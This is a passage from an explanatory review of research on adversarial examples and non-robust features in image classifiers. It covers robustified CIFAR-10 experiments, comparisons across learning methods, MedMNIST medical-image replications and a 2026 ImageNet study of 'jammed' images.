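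The ratio measures transfer between networks, which is a proxy for use of the data's features. It misclassifies an accidental weakness as a feature of the data if all the copies share it, and an attack on a real pattern as a bug if only one copy learned that pattern. According to the paper, the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

### Why the robustified set gives limited robustness

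In the same paper, adversarial training gave much higher robust accuracy than standard training on a robustified version of CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255, robust accuracy was 83.2% for the adversarially trained network and 42.2% for the network trained on the robustified set. At 8/255, the accuracies were 61.6% and 2.0%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had already questioned how robust such networks are. They tested their network with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is more reliable than projected gradient descent alone. Its robust accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, and about 12% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Without random flips and crops during training, the ℓ2 figure fell to 8%.

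Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone and that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds little evidence at 8/255 that bugs explain the gap, since only 6.4% of successful attacks on the network trained on the robustified set had a ratio below 0.05. Most attacks changed features that other networks trained on the same set also used, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again.

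To check this, the paper built another robustified set from the activations of the newly trained network. The images in this set mostly resembled their random starting images, as they do with a standard network. The paper attributes this to the entanglement that Springer and colleagues described, in which robust features contain useful non-robust ones.

The definitions allow for this result. The robustified dataset fixes the values of C's features only at its own images, and functions that agree on those images can still differ in robust usefulness. The gap therefore shows that copying the features' values into a dataset doesn't preserve their stability, but it doesn't show that C's own features are non-robust. Both papers measured the robust accuracy of a newly trained network, not the robust usefulness of C's features.

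### Usefulness under other ways of learning

Li and colleagues also argue that the non-robust features aren't truly useful, because they work only for supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. They compared it with three methods that learn from unlabelled images:

- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations;
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
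- diffusion models, which remove noise from an image.

Li and colleagues trained networks with each of the four methods on the robustified set and on the non-robust control. For the methods that don't use labels, they then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations, using the labels of the same set. The relative usefulness of a set is the accuracy on ordinary test images after training on that set, divided by the accuracy after training on the original images. They report the lowest value across the four methods.

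| Dataset | Robustified set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With supervised learning alone, the two CIFAR-10 sets had looked about equally useful, scoring 0.854 and 0.823. Guessing scores above zero on this scale. For example, if the original images give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, guessing scores 0.125.

This measure differs from usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it. E[y f(x)] depends only on the feature and the data, so a feature can't be useful for one learning method and useless for another. Li and colleagues measure whether a learner finds the feature and keeps it in its representation. Training without labels does little to make a learner represent a faint perturbation that is unrelated to the visible content of the image. A feature can therefore score low in their experiment and still be highly useful by the original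 definition.

The reverse experiment is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues made perturbations with a contrastive network. Contrastive learning on the perturbed images reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised learning, which did use the labels, reached only 18.7%. Different learning methods seem to rely on different fragile patterns.

Attacks also transferred poorly between methods. An attack on the contrastive loss at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 reduced a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the usual classification loss reduced supervised accuracy to 0.8%. But when Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack to just move each image's representation as far as possible, accuracy fell to 33.2%, so some of the apparent difference came from the details of the contrastive loss.

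These results weaken the claim that non-robust features are as natural to any learner as the features people use, but not the narrower claim that these features predict labels and supervised networks can learn them.

### Medical images

In April 2026, Mouton and colleagues repeated the random relabelling on five sets of small medical images from MedMNIST, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound images. They used ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that common classes wouldn't dominate.

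Networks trained on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five sets. Balanced accuracy was 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The general pattern was the same at a radius of 8/255.

Like the original experiments, this study uses accuracy as a proxy for usefulness. It has no version with fixed wrong labels, so leaked robust features could explain some of the results. However, the networks trained on relabelled images had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so the features they learned were fragile when combined.

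Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and adversarial training on ordinary images and on images with artificial changes, such as blur, noise and altered contrast:

| Dataset and training | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

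According to Mouton and colleagues, non-robust features explain why standard training gives higher accuracy than adversarial training on ordinary images and lower accuracy on altered ones. Adversarial training was better on the altered images in four of the five datasets, all but PneumoniaMNIST. This comparison is less direct than the relabelling experiment, because adversarial training changes more than the choice of features. The researchers also didn't train any network to handle the altered images, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

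### Can non-robust features mislead without an attack?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, a paper from October 2026, claim that non-robust features can mislead a standard network on images that nobody has altered. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Which network is right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
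| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard one | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images "jammed" and attribute the standard network's errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. To test this, they removed fine detail by filtering out high spatial frequencies. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from none. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had got right.

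The fine detail had almost no effect by itself. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it from a jammed image onto an image that both networks classified correctly, the wrong label transferred too in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the coarse structure of the same image.

The choice of images weakens this evidence. Zhang and colleagues selected the jammed images because the standard network misclassified them, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Some of these errors were probably narrow enough that a slight change would reverse them, whether or not a non-robust feature caused them.

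The cropping experiment is consistent with this explanation. After Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% at the edges and resized the images, 738 images left the jammed group and 873 joined it. They interpret the turnover as vulnerability moving between images. Comparing two standard networks trained from different random starts would show how much of the turnover is ordinary disagreement between networks.

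The study measures disagreement between two networks, not the usefulness of any feature. Even if its interpretation is right, it doesn't conflict with the definitions, because a useful feature can still point to the wrong label on some ordinary inputs. The standard network was also 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the robust one. It correctly classified 5,002 images that the robust network got wrong, and misclassified 2,140 that the robust network got right.
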